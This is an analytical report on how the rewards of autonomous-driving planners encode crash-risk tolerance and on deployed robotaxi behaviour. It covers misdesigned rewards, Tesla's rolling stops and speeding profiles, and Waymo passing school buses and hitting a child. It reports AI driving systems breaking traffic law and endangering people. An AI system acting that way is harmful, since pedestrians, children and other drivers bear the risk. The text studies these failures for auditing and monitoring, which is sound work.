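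For comparison, Knox and colleagues use police-reported crashes per kilometre among American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group with the highest crash rate. They multiply that rate by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of the same age. Since the United States lets 16-year-olds drive but bans drunk driving, the level of risk that society accepts probably lies between these two rates.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" examines ten rewards closely. For nine of them, it was possible to calculate how likely a crash would have to be before the reward favoured staying parked over driving. Seven of the nine scored a crash above staying parked, so they would favour driving however likely a crash was. For example, the reward published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 gives one point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for a total wreck. On a one-kilometre route, crashing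 halfway earns about 500 points and staying parked earns none.

The other two rewards are the junction reward and one that accepts a collision about every kilometre. The latter accepts the least risk of the nine, but it still allows a crash rate 2,000 times that of the drunk teenager.

These were hand-written rewards for research, mostly in simulation, and one was for a racing game. Their designers also had a reason to keep crash penalties small, because a beginner policy that is penalized heavily for every collision may learn not to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a developer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper level as the driving improves. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by hand until the driving looked satisfactory, and none had derived the weights from an acceptable crash rate.

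### Applying the test to a learned reward

Knox and colleagues also suggest using their checks on learned rewards. Staying parked is never an option for a planner that scores a few seconds of driving, so the auditor needs another safe option, such as waiting for the next gap.

Suppose a merge would save four seconds with a closeness of only 0.1, and waiting scores 0. The developer has set the crash score to −10 by hand because crash-free recordings don't limit how negative it should be.

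| Driver's reward | Successful merge | Crash | Crash risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.5 × 4 − 5 × 0.1 = 1.5 | −10 | 1.5 / 11.5 = 13% |
| Aggressive | 1 × 4 − 2 × 0.1 = 3.8 | −10 | 3.8 / 13.8 = 28% |

Both rewards give a crash the same penalty, but a car using the aggressive reward will merge at up to twice the crash risk because that reward gives merging a higher score. A developer who reuses a hand-set crash penalty for another driver type therefore changes how much risk the car takes, even though the penalty stays the same.

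Both figures are far too high. If a good driver crashes once every 100,000 kilometres and merges once every 5 kilometres, the crash risk per merge has to stay below one in 20,000, even if merging caused every crash. To meet that limit, the crash score would have to be about −30,000 for the cautious reward and −76,000 for the aggressive one.

An auditor can test how much crash risk a neural scorer accepts, even though it has no crash weight to read. The auditor shrinks the gap in a simulated merge until merging scores the same as waiting, then estimates how often merges into a gap of that size end in a collision. The estimate has to use data from the place where the car will drive, because the collision rate depends on how the drivers behind react.

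The test is worth repeating for each kind of road user, because a single figure for all collisions would hide how the reward ranks them. One of the published rewards subtracted 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian and 50 for hitting anything else, so a dented bumper counted the same as an injured pedestrian.

Passing is only a minimum. A reward that requires driving slightly safer than a drunk teenager's would set a higher standard than all nine of these, but it would still fall far below British law's standard of a careful and competent driver.

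### When the labels ask for aggression

Preference comparisons can remove an existing crash penalty. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) trained agents for the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The game's default reward gives overtaking a weight of 0.5 and collisions a penalty weight of 0.5, and it penalizes faster impacts more.

The team recorded 79 races. Experts watched the videos and ranked races with the same car from most aggressive to most timid, treating collisions, trips off the track and overtaking attempts as signs of aggression. The rankings gave 118 comparisons. The program then refitted only the reward's overtaking and collision weights, once to favour the more aggressive races and once to favour the more timid ones.

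| Reward | Overtaking weight | Collision penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Aggressive | 2.7 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Timid | 0 | 2.4 |

Relative to overtaking, collisions had at most 1/25 as much weight in the aggressive reward as in the default one. The team fitted these weights with its own method, which limits the influence of comparisons that the model fits poorly. The usual Bradley-Terry fit also removed the collision penalty from the aggressive reward entirely, so the team's method doesn't explain the low weight.

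New agents trained on each reward and then raced from last place against 19 opponents. The aggressive agents collided and left the track significantly more often than agents with the default reward. They did not overtake significantly more or finish significantly higher, since a car that spins after a collision loses places. The timid agents collided less, overtook less and finished lower.

This was a racing game, and the experts were labelling aggression. Because they counted collisions in a driver's favour, a correct fit should produce a collision penalty near zero. The fit might even have turned the penalty into a bonus if the program had allowed negative weights, but it kept every weight between 0 and 15.

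The timid penalty of 2.4 is weak evidence of how much a timid driver minds a collision, because the timid reward matched its own labels poorly. Its agreement with them was about −0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means it ordered only about 37 per cent of the pairs as the experts did. Muslimani and colleagues also chose which saved version of each agent to evaluate by how clearly it showed the intended style, which probably widened the contrast between styles.

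The experiment still matters for road cars because developers ask raters similar questions. Annotators for TrajHF, a planner that Li Auto helped build, had to choose the more aggressive of two trajectories. If some trajectories include a crash or near-crash, the program can fit the raters' answers by adjusting how it scores danger, so a question about style ends up determining the collision penalty. A developer can prevent this by fixing that penalty before fitting the style and by showing raters only safe trajectories.

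### A filter ahead of the learned score

DriveIRL, the Motional planner from Las Vegas, goes further and handles part of the safety decision outside the reward. Its candidate trajectories have accelerations from −5 to 1.5 m/s², and a safety filter checks each trajectory before the network scores it.

The filter simulates the car following a candidate for one second and then braking firmly at 2.5 m/s². Meanwhile, the vehicle ahead in the simulation brakes hard at 3.5 m/s². If the gap between them falls below 1.5 metres, the filter drops the candidate. The planner repeats this check in every planning cycle, so the car should always have a way to stop.

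Suppose two vehicles are travelling at 15 metres per second, the speed limit on the Strip. The one in front needs 32 metres to stop. The one behind needs 60, because it covers 15 metres in the first second and another 45 while braking. It must therefore keep a gap of about 28 metres, or nearly two seconds, and slightly more to allow for the time the brakes take to build up. If the demonstrators liked one-second gaps, the learned reward might score them highly too, but the filter would still exclude those candidates, however much weight the reward put on saving time.

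Phan-Minh and colleagues also used safety checks to correct the demonstrations. A recorded path never matches a generated candidate exactly, so training treats the nearest candidate as the driver's choice. They removed possibly unsafe candidates before picking the nearest one. When they skipped this step, the planner became much more dangerous.

| Version, in 1,000 replayed scenes | Collision rate | Tailgating rate |
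|---|---|---|
| Full scorer | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| Possibly unsafe candidates kept as demonstrations | 0.036 | 0.049 |
| Time to collision removed from the features | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Information on the vehicle ahead removed | 0.004 | 0.035 |

Although the demonstrators were skilled drivers at work, copying the candidates nearest to their paths gave about 36 collisions instead of one. Removing time to collision had an even larger effect. These tests appear to have run without the filter, so they show how much the planner's safety depends on what the learned scorer can measure.

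The filter itself made a smaller difference. In 3,000 other scenes, it reduced the collision rate from 0.003 to 0.001 (about nine collisions to three) and the tailgating rate from 0.017 to 0.006. Comfort and progress fell slightly. A few collisions remained despite a rule designed to prevent them, because the replayed vehicles didn't always behave as the filter assumed.

On the Strip, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles without the filter, and the operator took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter it managed 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where the test rules required it. These drives were too short to prove much, and in Motional's later, longer tests, DriveIRL with a filter still needed a safety takeover every 6.76 miles.

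#### What the training data left out

DriveIRL's 556 hours of driving contain no lane changes. The team mainly wanted the car to follow traffic well, so they removed every scene in which the driver changed lanes or strayed far from the lane. In 90 per cent of the remaining scenes the car went straight, and in 29 per cent it never moved.

Cautious and aggressive drivers differ most in how they merge and which gaps they take, and DriveIRL's reward captures neither. The published clips do show smooth lane changes, presumably because the route called for them. DriveIRL's record is therefore evidence only about following other vehicles, and doesn't show that a learned reward is safe for merging.

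The collision rate also leaves out some crashes. Phan-Minh and colleagues counted only collisions at the front of the car, because replayed vehicles don't brake for it. That is reasonable when the car is following traffic, but when it is merging, the count would miss the most likely accident, in which the car cuts in and the vehicle behind hits it.

### Safety rules inside the training

Several newer planners combine safety rules with human driving during training instead of filtering candidates on the road. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, start with 8,192 possible trajectories and give each one two scores. One measures how close it is to the recorded human path. The other is the NavSim score, which combines checks on collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision and comfort:

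NavSim score = no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

The network learns to give each trajectory a probability proportional to

(similarity to the human path)^0.1 × (NavSim score)

A trajectory that causes a collision or leaves the road scores zero, and no amount of similarity can rescue it.

A second round of training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred output relative to a rejected one. The preferred trajectory is the one with the best combined score, and the rejected one is the most human-like trajectory with a NavSim score below 0.3. These preferences come entirely from the rules and the recording, with no person comparing trajectories.

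| Training signal | Collision score | Time-to-collision score | Progress | NavSim score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving only | 97.6 | 92.9 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Rules only | 95.3 | 88.7 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 93.6 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| Both, then DPO | 98.5 | 94.8 | 84.3 | 90.0 |

All of these scores are out of 100, and higher is better. The planner trained on rules alone made the most progress but had the worst collision score. Learning from human driving apparently restrained the other planners in ways that the rules didn't cover, so training without human demonstrations isn't a safe way to avoid the differences between types of driver.

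The rules also imply a risk tolerance, which the indifference test can reveal. A plan that makes full progress safely scores 1, and a collision scores 0. A plan that stays still when it could have moved scores 7/12, or 0.58, because it passes every check except progress. A planner that maximised its expected score would move off unless the chance of a collision was above 42 per cent. NavSim's score is meant to rank planners and gives each plan one definite outcome, so its design didn't require an acceptable crash risk. But a network trained on these scores has to act when it can't be sure of the outcome.

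Progress can also make up for a failed time-to-collision check. A plan that fails the check but makes full progress scores 0.58 as well. In the first round of training, it ranks level with a perfect plan if it is about 1.9 metres closer to the human path at each of the trajectory's eight points. The second round doesn't correct this, since 0.58 is well above the rejection cut-off.

The human drivers in this benchmark passed every time-to-collision check, so the weakness hardly shows. If the demonstrators had habitually left short gaps, the same formula would score a plan with those gaps higher than a safer plan that stayed two metres further back.

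On the road, the planner follows the trajectory to which the network assigns the highest probability, and the published design includes no final check. In a closed-loop simulator with more demanding routes, it completed 31 per cent of the routes within the time limit and without a traffic violation, about the same as the best older planner in the comparison.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, keep the safety scores in the reward that the planner uses while driving. Their network predicts each score, and the planner adds up the logarithms:

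R = 0.1 log(similarity) + 0.5 log(no collision) + 0.5 log(on the road) + log(progress, time to collision and comfort combined)

The logarithm of a number near zero is very negative, so good progress can't compensate for a near-certain collision. The small weight on similarity is meant to put safety before style.

The formula is much weaker when the danger is uncertain. The weight of 0.5 amounts to taking a square root, which softens the penalty. If we read the predicted collision score as the probability of no collision, a plan with full progress and a score of 0.34 scores the same as staying still, because √0.34 = 0.58. The reward would therefore accept a 66 per cent chance of a collision. If the time-to-collision score fell by as much as the collision score, the limit would be about 47 per cent. The network's scores may not be accurate probabilities, so these figures describe the formula,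 not the car's actual crash rate.

Chen and colleagues tested the planner only against traffic that doesn't react to it, where it scored 89.6. That test doesn't show how the reward would trade progress against risk among drivers who may or may not give way.

| Planner | Where the safety rules act | Can other terms outweigh them on the road? |
|---|---|---|
| Gran Turismo agents | In a learned collision weight | Yes |
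| Shang and colleagues | In training | Yes, because nothing checks the chosen plan |
| Chen and colleagues | In the reward, as predicted scores | Yes, unless a collision or leaving the road looks almost certain |
| Phan-Minh and colleagues | In a filter before scoring | No, for the hazards that the filter checks |

### The driver inside the filter

A filter sets the firmest limit of these designs, but it has to predict what other people will do, and that prediction assumes a certain type of driver. DriveIRL's filter assumes that the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than 3.5 m/s², although a vehicle may brake at 8 m/s² in an emergency.

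The consequences are milder than they sound because the filter assumes its own car brakes gently, which leaves a reserve for mistakes about the other vehicle. In the example at 15 metres per second, a vehicle braking at 8 m/s² stops in 14 metres instead of 32. The car behind would hit it if braking at only the assumed 2.5 m/s², but can avoid the collision by braking at about 4, and the generator offers candidates that brake at 5. On a wet road or with worn tyres, the reserve may be gone.

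Merging is harder because the filter has to predict what the driver behind will do, and DriveIRL's check doesn't cover that driver. The table gives the gap a filter would require, with the same 1.5-metre margin, for a merge at 20 metres per second in front of a car travelling at 25.

| Assumed driver behind | Distance closed before speeds match | Gap required |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts in 1 s, brakes at 3 m/s² | 9.2 m | 10.7 m |
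| Reacts in 2.5 s, brakes at 3 m/s² | 16.7 m | 18.2 m |
| Reacts in 1 s, brakes at 1 m/s² | 17.5 m | 19.0 m |
| Reacts in 2.5 s, brakes at 1 m/s² | 25.0 m | 26.5 m |

A filter built around the quick, cooperative driver in the first row would approve a gap of 15 metres, and each of the other three drivers would then hit the car. The same filter and reward can therefore work well in a city where drivers make room and fail in one where they don't. Developers who move a planner to a new city need to check the filter's assumptions against local recordings as carefully as they check the reward's weights.

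Those assumptions should be based on the slowest local drivers, not the average one. If one driver in twenty reacts slowly, a filter based on the average will approve many merges that are safe only if that driver reacts quickly. Preparing for the slowest drivers may make the car wait a long time, because gaps of 26.5 metres are scarce in heavy traffic, and the developer will be under pressure to relax the rule. Anyone who relaxes it should have to produce the same evidence as someone who changes the reward.

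The filter's errors matter more with an aggressive reward, because the planner then tends to pick a candidate that only just passes the filter. With a cautious reward, the chosen candidate usually passes with plenty of room, so a small error about the driver behind does no harm. A filter that performed well with a cautious reward may therefore allow more collisions when the reward is aggressive, and developers should test it with the most aggressive reward they intend to offer.

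A filter may also reject every candidate, for example when another car cuts in sharply. The planner then needs a fallback, such as braking as hard as it safely can. In one of the Las Vegas clips, DriveIRL mishandled a sharp cut-in and the operator had to take over, although it handled another sharp cut-in at about 10 metres per second.

### Rude but not dangerous

Much of what people dislike about aggressive drivers would pass a collision check. A car can always merge into an 11-metre gap in front of the cooperative driver from the first row without a crash, but that driver has to brake at 3 m/s² each time. The car could also close the gap ahead to keep another driver out, stop across a junction in a queue, or roll through a stop sign at an empty crossroads, as some Teslas have done.

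The reward still determines which maneuver the car makes among those the filter allows. If the filter passes both the gentle merge and the cut-in, a car using the aggressive driver's reward will cut in, just as it would without a filter. Most of the results above also don't account for the people who braked for the car. The NavSim score has no term for braking that the car forces on others, and DriveIRL's comfort score covers only the people inside the car.

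A developer can add a second limit for courtesy. If the filter rejected any merge that forced the driver behind to brake harder than 1.5 m/s², the cooperative driver would get a gap of 14.8 metres instead of 10.7. Alternatively, the developer could add a penalty for forced braking to the reward, like the feature that Huang and colleagues used for highway driving. The developer would have to fix the penalty's weight for every style, since a weight learned from aggressive drivers might be close to zero.

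The courtesy limit can reasonably follow local custom, as long as the collision limit stays the same for every passenger and every driving style. A short gap that offends drivers in one city may be the normal way to join a queue in another, where a car that waits for a larger gap never gets in and holds up everyone behind it.

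## Judge the behaviour on public roads

Some self-driving cars on public roads already speed, roll through stop signs and move off before a pedestrian has finished crossing, as impatient drivers do. A car may do these things because it learned them from human drivers, because an engineer programmed them deliberately, or because it misread a sign. Outsiders can't inspect the planners inside Tesla's and Waymo's cars, so they have to rely on recall filings, manuals, regulators' files and eyewitness reports.

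### A rolling stop that Tesla programmed

The clearest example of a human habit in a deployed car is a Tesla function that didn't come from a learned reward. In October 2020, Tesla sent an update to customers testing Full Self-Driving that let their cars go through all-way stops, junctions where every driver has to stop, without stopping. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the driver had to have enabled the function in the profile settings, and the car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph in good visibility, with no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. Every road into the junction also had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition wasn't met, the car stopped completely.

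In January 2022, Tesla discussed the function twice with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and then recalled 53,822 vehicles to switch it off with another software update. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or field reports linked to the function, so monitoring for those over 15 months would have found nothing.

The function was also available to drivers who did not want an aggressive car. *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes* (Nedelea, 2022) describes three profiles, Chill, Average and Assertive, and the car could roll through stops in two of them. These were Average and Assertive, according to the in-car text quoted by Futurism. Assertive also shortened the following distance, so a driver who chose it for either behaviour got both.

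The written conditions kept the risk low. At 5.6 mph a car covers 2.5 metres per second and can brake to a halt in well under a metre. But the conditions only protected people whom the car had detected. A full stop is most useful when the driver or the software has missed someone, because it gives them a second chance to look.

Anyone could read these conditions and object to them, and Tesla could remove the function with one update. A learned reward can produce the same behaviour without any such list. Suppose rolling through an empty junction saves two seconds without bringing the car close to anyone. The aggressive driver's weights from the merging example give this a reward of 2 and the cautious driver's give it 1, while a full stop scores 0. The aggressive driver would roll through 88 per cent of the time and the cautious driver 73 per cent, but a planner maximising either reward would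 do so every time. The reward has no feature for obeying the law, so even a cautious driver's weights lead to an illegal rolling stop, and seeing one is poor evidence that the car learned from aggressive drivers.

### From Assertive to Mad Max

Tesla's profiles have changed several times since then. The manual page Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes five, with Sloth as the default.

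| Profile | Speed | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Under the speed limit | Not described |
| Chill | Keeps to slower lanes | Minimal |
| Standard | Normal, matching the flow of traffic | Not described |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent than Hurry |

Only Sloth's description mentions the speed limit, and none of the descriptions mentions the gap to other cars. In an earlier edition, Tesla let drivers set a percentage by which the car could exceed the detected limit. An auditor could at least check that number. For example, a 20 per cent offset allows 30 mph where the limit is 25. Drivers can now choose a mode but not a maximum speed, according to Larry's World's *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*.

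Besides the chosen profile, the software bases the car's speed on navigation data, posted limits, the speed of surrounding traffic and "historical data from other Tesla vehicles". Other people's habits could affect the car's speed through the last two, even without a learned reward. If everyone nearby is speeding, a car that matches their speed will presumably speed too. The manual doesn't specify whether people or software were driving when Tesla collected the historical data. That data could therefore raise the car's speed on roads where human drivers, or an earlier version of the software, had been speeding.

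A former labeler told Reuters about speeding in Tesla's Mad Max mode. The speeding could have come from a target that engineers set for the profile, from the recorded speeds of other Teslas, or from a network trained on clips of customers speeding. The published evidence doesn't show which.

In its manual, Tesla tells drivers in newly eligible countries to be extra attentive because the software has to adapt over time to local roads, traffic patterns and driving behaviour. Until it has adapted, the driver has to make up for any mismatch.

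### Red lights and school zones

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving, covering about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Most reports concerned cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. In six cases, the car crashed after running a red light.

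These don't look much like inherited preferences. Many drivers speed to save time, but few choose to drive into oncoming traffic. According to some complaints, the car had failed to detect or display the correct state of the traffic light. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action, which suggests that something about the site caused the software's errors. But at least some cars stopped fully at a red light and then drove on, and the file contains no explanation. An outside observer might not be able to tell whether a car had misread the signal or had a planner shaped by tired passengers' patience.

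By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. Its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), asked for detailed records by 19 January 2026. NHTSA doesn't appear to have announced a recall, a closure or a move to the next stage since. It upgraded another Tesla investigation in March 2026, but that one concerns cameras affected by glare, fog or dust, as Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* explains, so its progress isn't evidence about traffic violations.

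A more recent case concerns speeding, a habit that a car is more likely to pick up from people. In September 2026, a petitioner asked NHTSA to investigate whether Tesla's robotaxis exceed the limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and four incidents, with no crashes. The petitioner's evidence is three videos. NHTSA is reviewing the allegation and has not yet opened a defect investigation. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) puts the deadline for deciding whether to open one at about 21 January 2027, and notes that videos from the service's launch in June 2025 also showed speeding.

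Even if the allegation is true, the cause could be a perception error. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) links to an earlier report that a Belgian safety group found Tesla's supervised system often misreads speed limits. School-zone limits are especially easy to get wrong because many apply only at certain times. The car's logs could help identify the cause. If the software registered a limit of 20 mph and the car drove at 30, misreading the sign can't be the explanation. If it registered 30, the planner may have been doing what its designers wanted.

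### Waymo becomes more assertive

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a reputation for timid driving until it deliberately changed how its cars drove in 2025. In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), senior product manager Chris Ludwick said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

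David Margines, another product manager, argued that an assertive car is also more predictable, since it does what people expect of other drivers. The local news site SFist reported his remarks in June 2025 and noted, as an example, that the cars had begun to roll forward at a crosswalk once a pedestrian had nearly crossed. Margines said Waymo's data showed that such changes had made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data.

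The argument is plausible for drivers, who may run into the back of a car that hesitates where nobody else would. It is less convincing for pedestrians. One told Bindley that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had passed its front, which took him "off guard". People who had learned to expect Waymos to wait would find the new behaviour less predictable, at least for a while. Waymo could test its claim by publishing how often other drivers braked hard behind its cars, and how often pedestrians stopped or stepped back, before and after the change.

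The reported violations vary in seriousness and in the strength of the evidence. Police in San Bruno saw a Waymo make a U-turn despite a sign forbidding it. The evidence for a rolling stop is much weaker, because the resident who reported it had heard about it from a friend, and Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully. Ludwick wouldn't discuss individual incidents, but he defended crossing a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, on the grounds that drivers also aren't supposed to obstruct traffic. A careful and competent driver might well do the same. A simple count of violations would weight that manoeuvre and the illegal U-turn equally.

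Waymo's managers evidently chose the more assertive style. In their public remarks, they don't say whether engineers did this by changing rules, reward weights or training data, so the cars' resemblance to local taxi drivers isn't evidence that they learned from those drivers. The benefits and drawbacks of the change can also fall on different people. One regular passenger was happy to take Waymos downtown once they drove more boldly, although she sometimes found them uncomfortably close to other cars.

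### Why Waymos passed school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, Waymo robotaxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. This looks like impatience, and human drivers often do it too. Waymo's chief safety officer, quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, put violations by human drivers in Austin at more than 10,000 a year. A reward learned from recordings of Austin traffic could favour the same behaviour.

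Waymo gives a different explanation in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It says engineers had designed the cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. This feature caused no problem of this kind until a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. The system then sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

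Suppose, for example, that a planner subtracts 10 points for blocking a bus and 4 for passing one that is loading children. If it predicts a 10 per cent chance that the car is blocking the bus, the expected penalty for waiting is 1 point and the car waits. If a new prediction method raises that chance to 60 per cent, the expected penalty rises to 6 points and the car passes, even though the weights haven't changed. Waymo hasn't published its scoring method, but an observer who saw only the driving could easily mistake a change in prediction for a change in preference.

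Waymo identified the first known case through its monitoring on 22 September and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing. In December, Waymo formally recalled the earlier software. The company linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

#### The violations continued

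The update didn't end the problem. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January the Austin school district had recorded 23 violations on bus-mounted cameras, some of them after the recall. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of the Atlanta violations came before the August software release, the fault Waymo described can't explain those.

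One of the later cases had a very different cause, a wrong answer from a remote assistant. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the incident, which happened in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

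The car had stopped where those four drivers had not, so it seems unlikely that it had learned to prefer passing buses. It drove on because a person gave it a wrong answer. The board is still investigating the probable cause of this and the other Austin incidents.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and pursues it. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later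 incidents.

### What the crash rates leave out

Despite these incidents, Waymo had 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (December 2025). BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports 80 per cent fewer crashes that caused any injury. NPR adds that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymos are safer than human drivers.

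At those rates, Waymo's cars would have nine serious-injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. That gap is evidence against the claim that assertive driving has made these cars more dangerous than people. But the crash rates don't include the school-bus violations, because those caused no collisions, so a car can have an excellent crash record and still take risks with children that a careful and competent driver wouldn't.

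The totals also don't isolate the effect of the new style. Waymo had already passed 100 million miles by July 2025, and much of that distance dates from years when its cars drove more timidly. Suppose a fleet had 95 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers over the first three-quarters of its miles, then became more assertive and had only 79 per cent fewer over the last quarter. It would still have 91 per cent fewer crashes overall. To show whether assertive driving increases crashes, Waymo would need to publish crash rates for each software version on comparable roads.

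A crash in January 2026 shows another limit of comparisons with human drivers. A Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, and the child had minor injuries. In a statement on its website, quoted by Blad, Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

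That is a real advantage in reaction and braking. But if the modelled human was also travelling at 17 mph, the comparison doesn't test whether that speed was sensible beside a school with children and double-parked cars nearby. By Waymo's figures, a car that braked equally hard over the same distance from 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her. Choosing a speed means trading time against risk, and a learned reward has to get that trade-off right. NHTSA's investigation includes how the car is meant to behave near schools at drop-off time.

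### What to monitor after release

#### Legal violations

Developers should count violations per opportunity, such as per stop sign or per loading school bus, and separately for each software version. The Waymo fault appeared with one release, so a yearly average would have made it look less frequent. The count shows whether the car breaks the law too often, but it doesn't identify the cause.

The circumstances in which a car speeds can help narrow down the cause. If the road is empty, the car isn't matching the flow of traffic. If it also detected the correct limit, the remaining explanations are a programmed target, speeds recorded from other cars, or something the planner learned. A clean legal record doesn't rule out inherited risk-taking, because a driver can leave uncomfortably short gaps without being cited.

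#### Near misses

Near misses provide evidence much faster than crashes. If a car has one crash per million miles and one near miss per thousand, 10,000 miles will produce about ten near misses but only a 1 per cent chance of a crash. The gaps and forced braking that developers should record in simulation are also the most useful measures on public roads, since both show what the planner imposed on others to save time.

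A short gap may still result from a mistake rather than a choice. Engineers can tell which from the logs if they record what the planner predicted. Suppose a merge left five metres. If the planner predicted 15, its model of the other driver was wrong. If it predicted five and merged anyway, either the reward rated the short gap as acceptable or the safety filter's limit was too loose.

#### Complaints from people outside the car

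Passengers may not report a driving habit that benefits them. Cyclists may not think to report a robotaxi on NHTSA's usual complaint form, because it is called a Vehicle Owner Questionnaire. The Waymo investigation began with a media report about a car passing a school bus, and the Austin school district then supplied much of the evidence from its cameras. Those cameras also record human drivers, so the footage can be used to judge human drivers and robotaxis by the same test.

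Complaints are useful for finding behaviour that the developer didn't think to measure, such as accelerating just behind a pedestrian. They are a poor measure of how common that behaviour is, because publicity produces more complaints and people may object more to a robot than to a human who does the same thing. Complaints also describe how the manoeuvre looked, so the developer can't tell from them whether the planner learned it.

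#### Differences between cities and profiles

Austin recorded 23 school-bus violations and Atlanta nine. To tell whether Waymos drove worse in Austin, we would also need to know how many loading buses the cars met in each city and what share of buses had cameras.

Inherited habits are easiest to identify when they don't match local driving. A car that speeds in a city where everyone speeds may be following the traffic. But the surrounding traffic can't explain why a car makes Pittsburgh's early left turn in Las Vegas, where oncoming drivers don't expect it. The turn must have come from the training data, the programming or a wrong prediction.

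Drivers choose their own profile, so a simple comparison between profiles can mislead. Suppose cars in both Standard and Hurry speed on 10 per cent of motorway miles and 2 per cent of city miles. If Hurry users do 80 per cent of their driving on motorways and Standard users do 20 per cent, Hurry cars will speed on 8.4 per cent of their miles and Standard cars on 3.6 per cent. Hurry's rate would be more than twice as high even though the two profiles behave identically. A fair comparison uses the same roads, times and software version, or replays the same scenes in simulation under each profile. If a difference remains, the profile is responsible, but engineers may have programmed it themselves.

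#### Tracing a habit to its source

Only the developer, or someone else with access to its training data, can show that a car inherited a habit from that data. One test is to retrain the planner without the demonstrations that contain the habit, then run the old and new versions in the scenes where the habit appeared. If the new version behaves differently and nothing else has changed, those demonstrations were at least part of the cause.

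Regulators can demand some of the necessary records. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks for the miles driven with the software engaged in each month, and for the software version, map version, location and type of violation in each incident. For crashes, it also asks for a timeline of what the system detected and planned, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. This is a good model for routine monitoring, but the 33 items requested for each incident don't include the speed profile. The vehicle logs that NHTSA also requested may contain it, but without a separate entry, regulators could easily miss whether cars using the Mad Max profile run more red lights than cars using Sloth.

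The public may never see the answers. In the separate investigation of poor visibility, Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page were fully redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction. NHTSA's information may also be incomplete. Jalopnik quotes the agency's finding, from the same investigation, that limits in Tesla's internal data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes.
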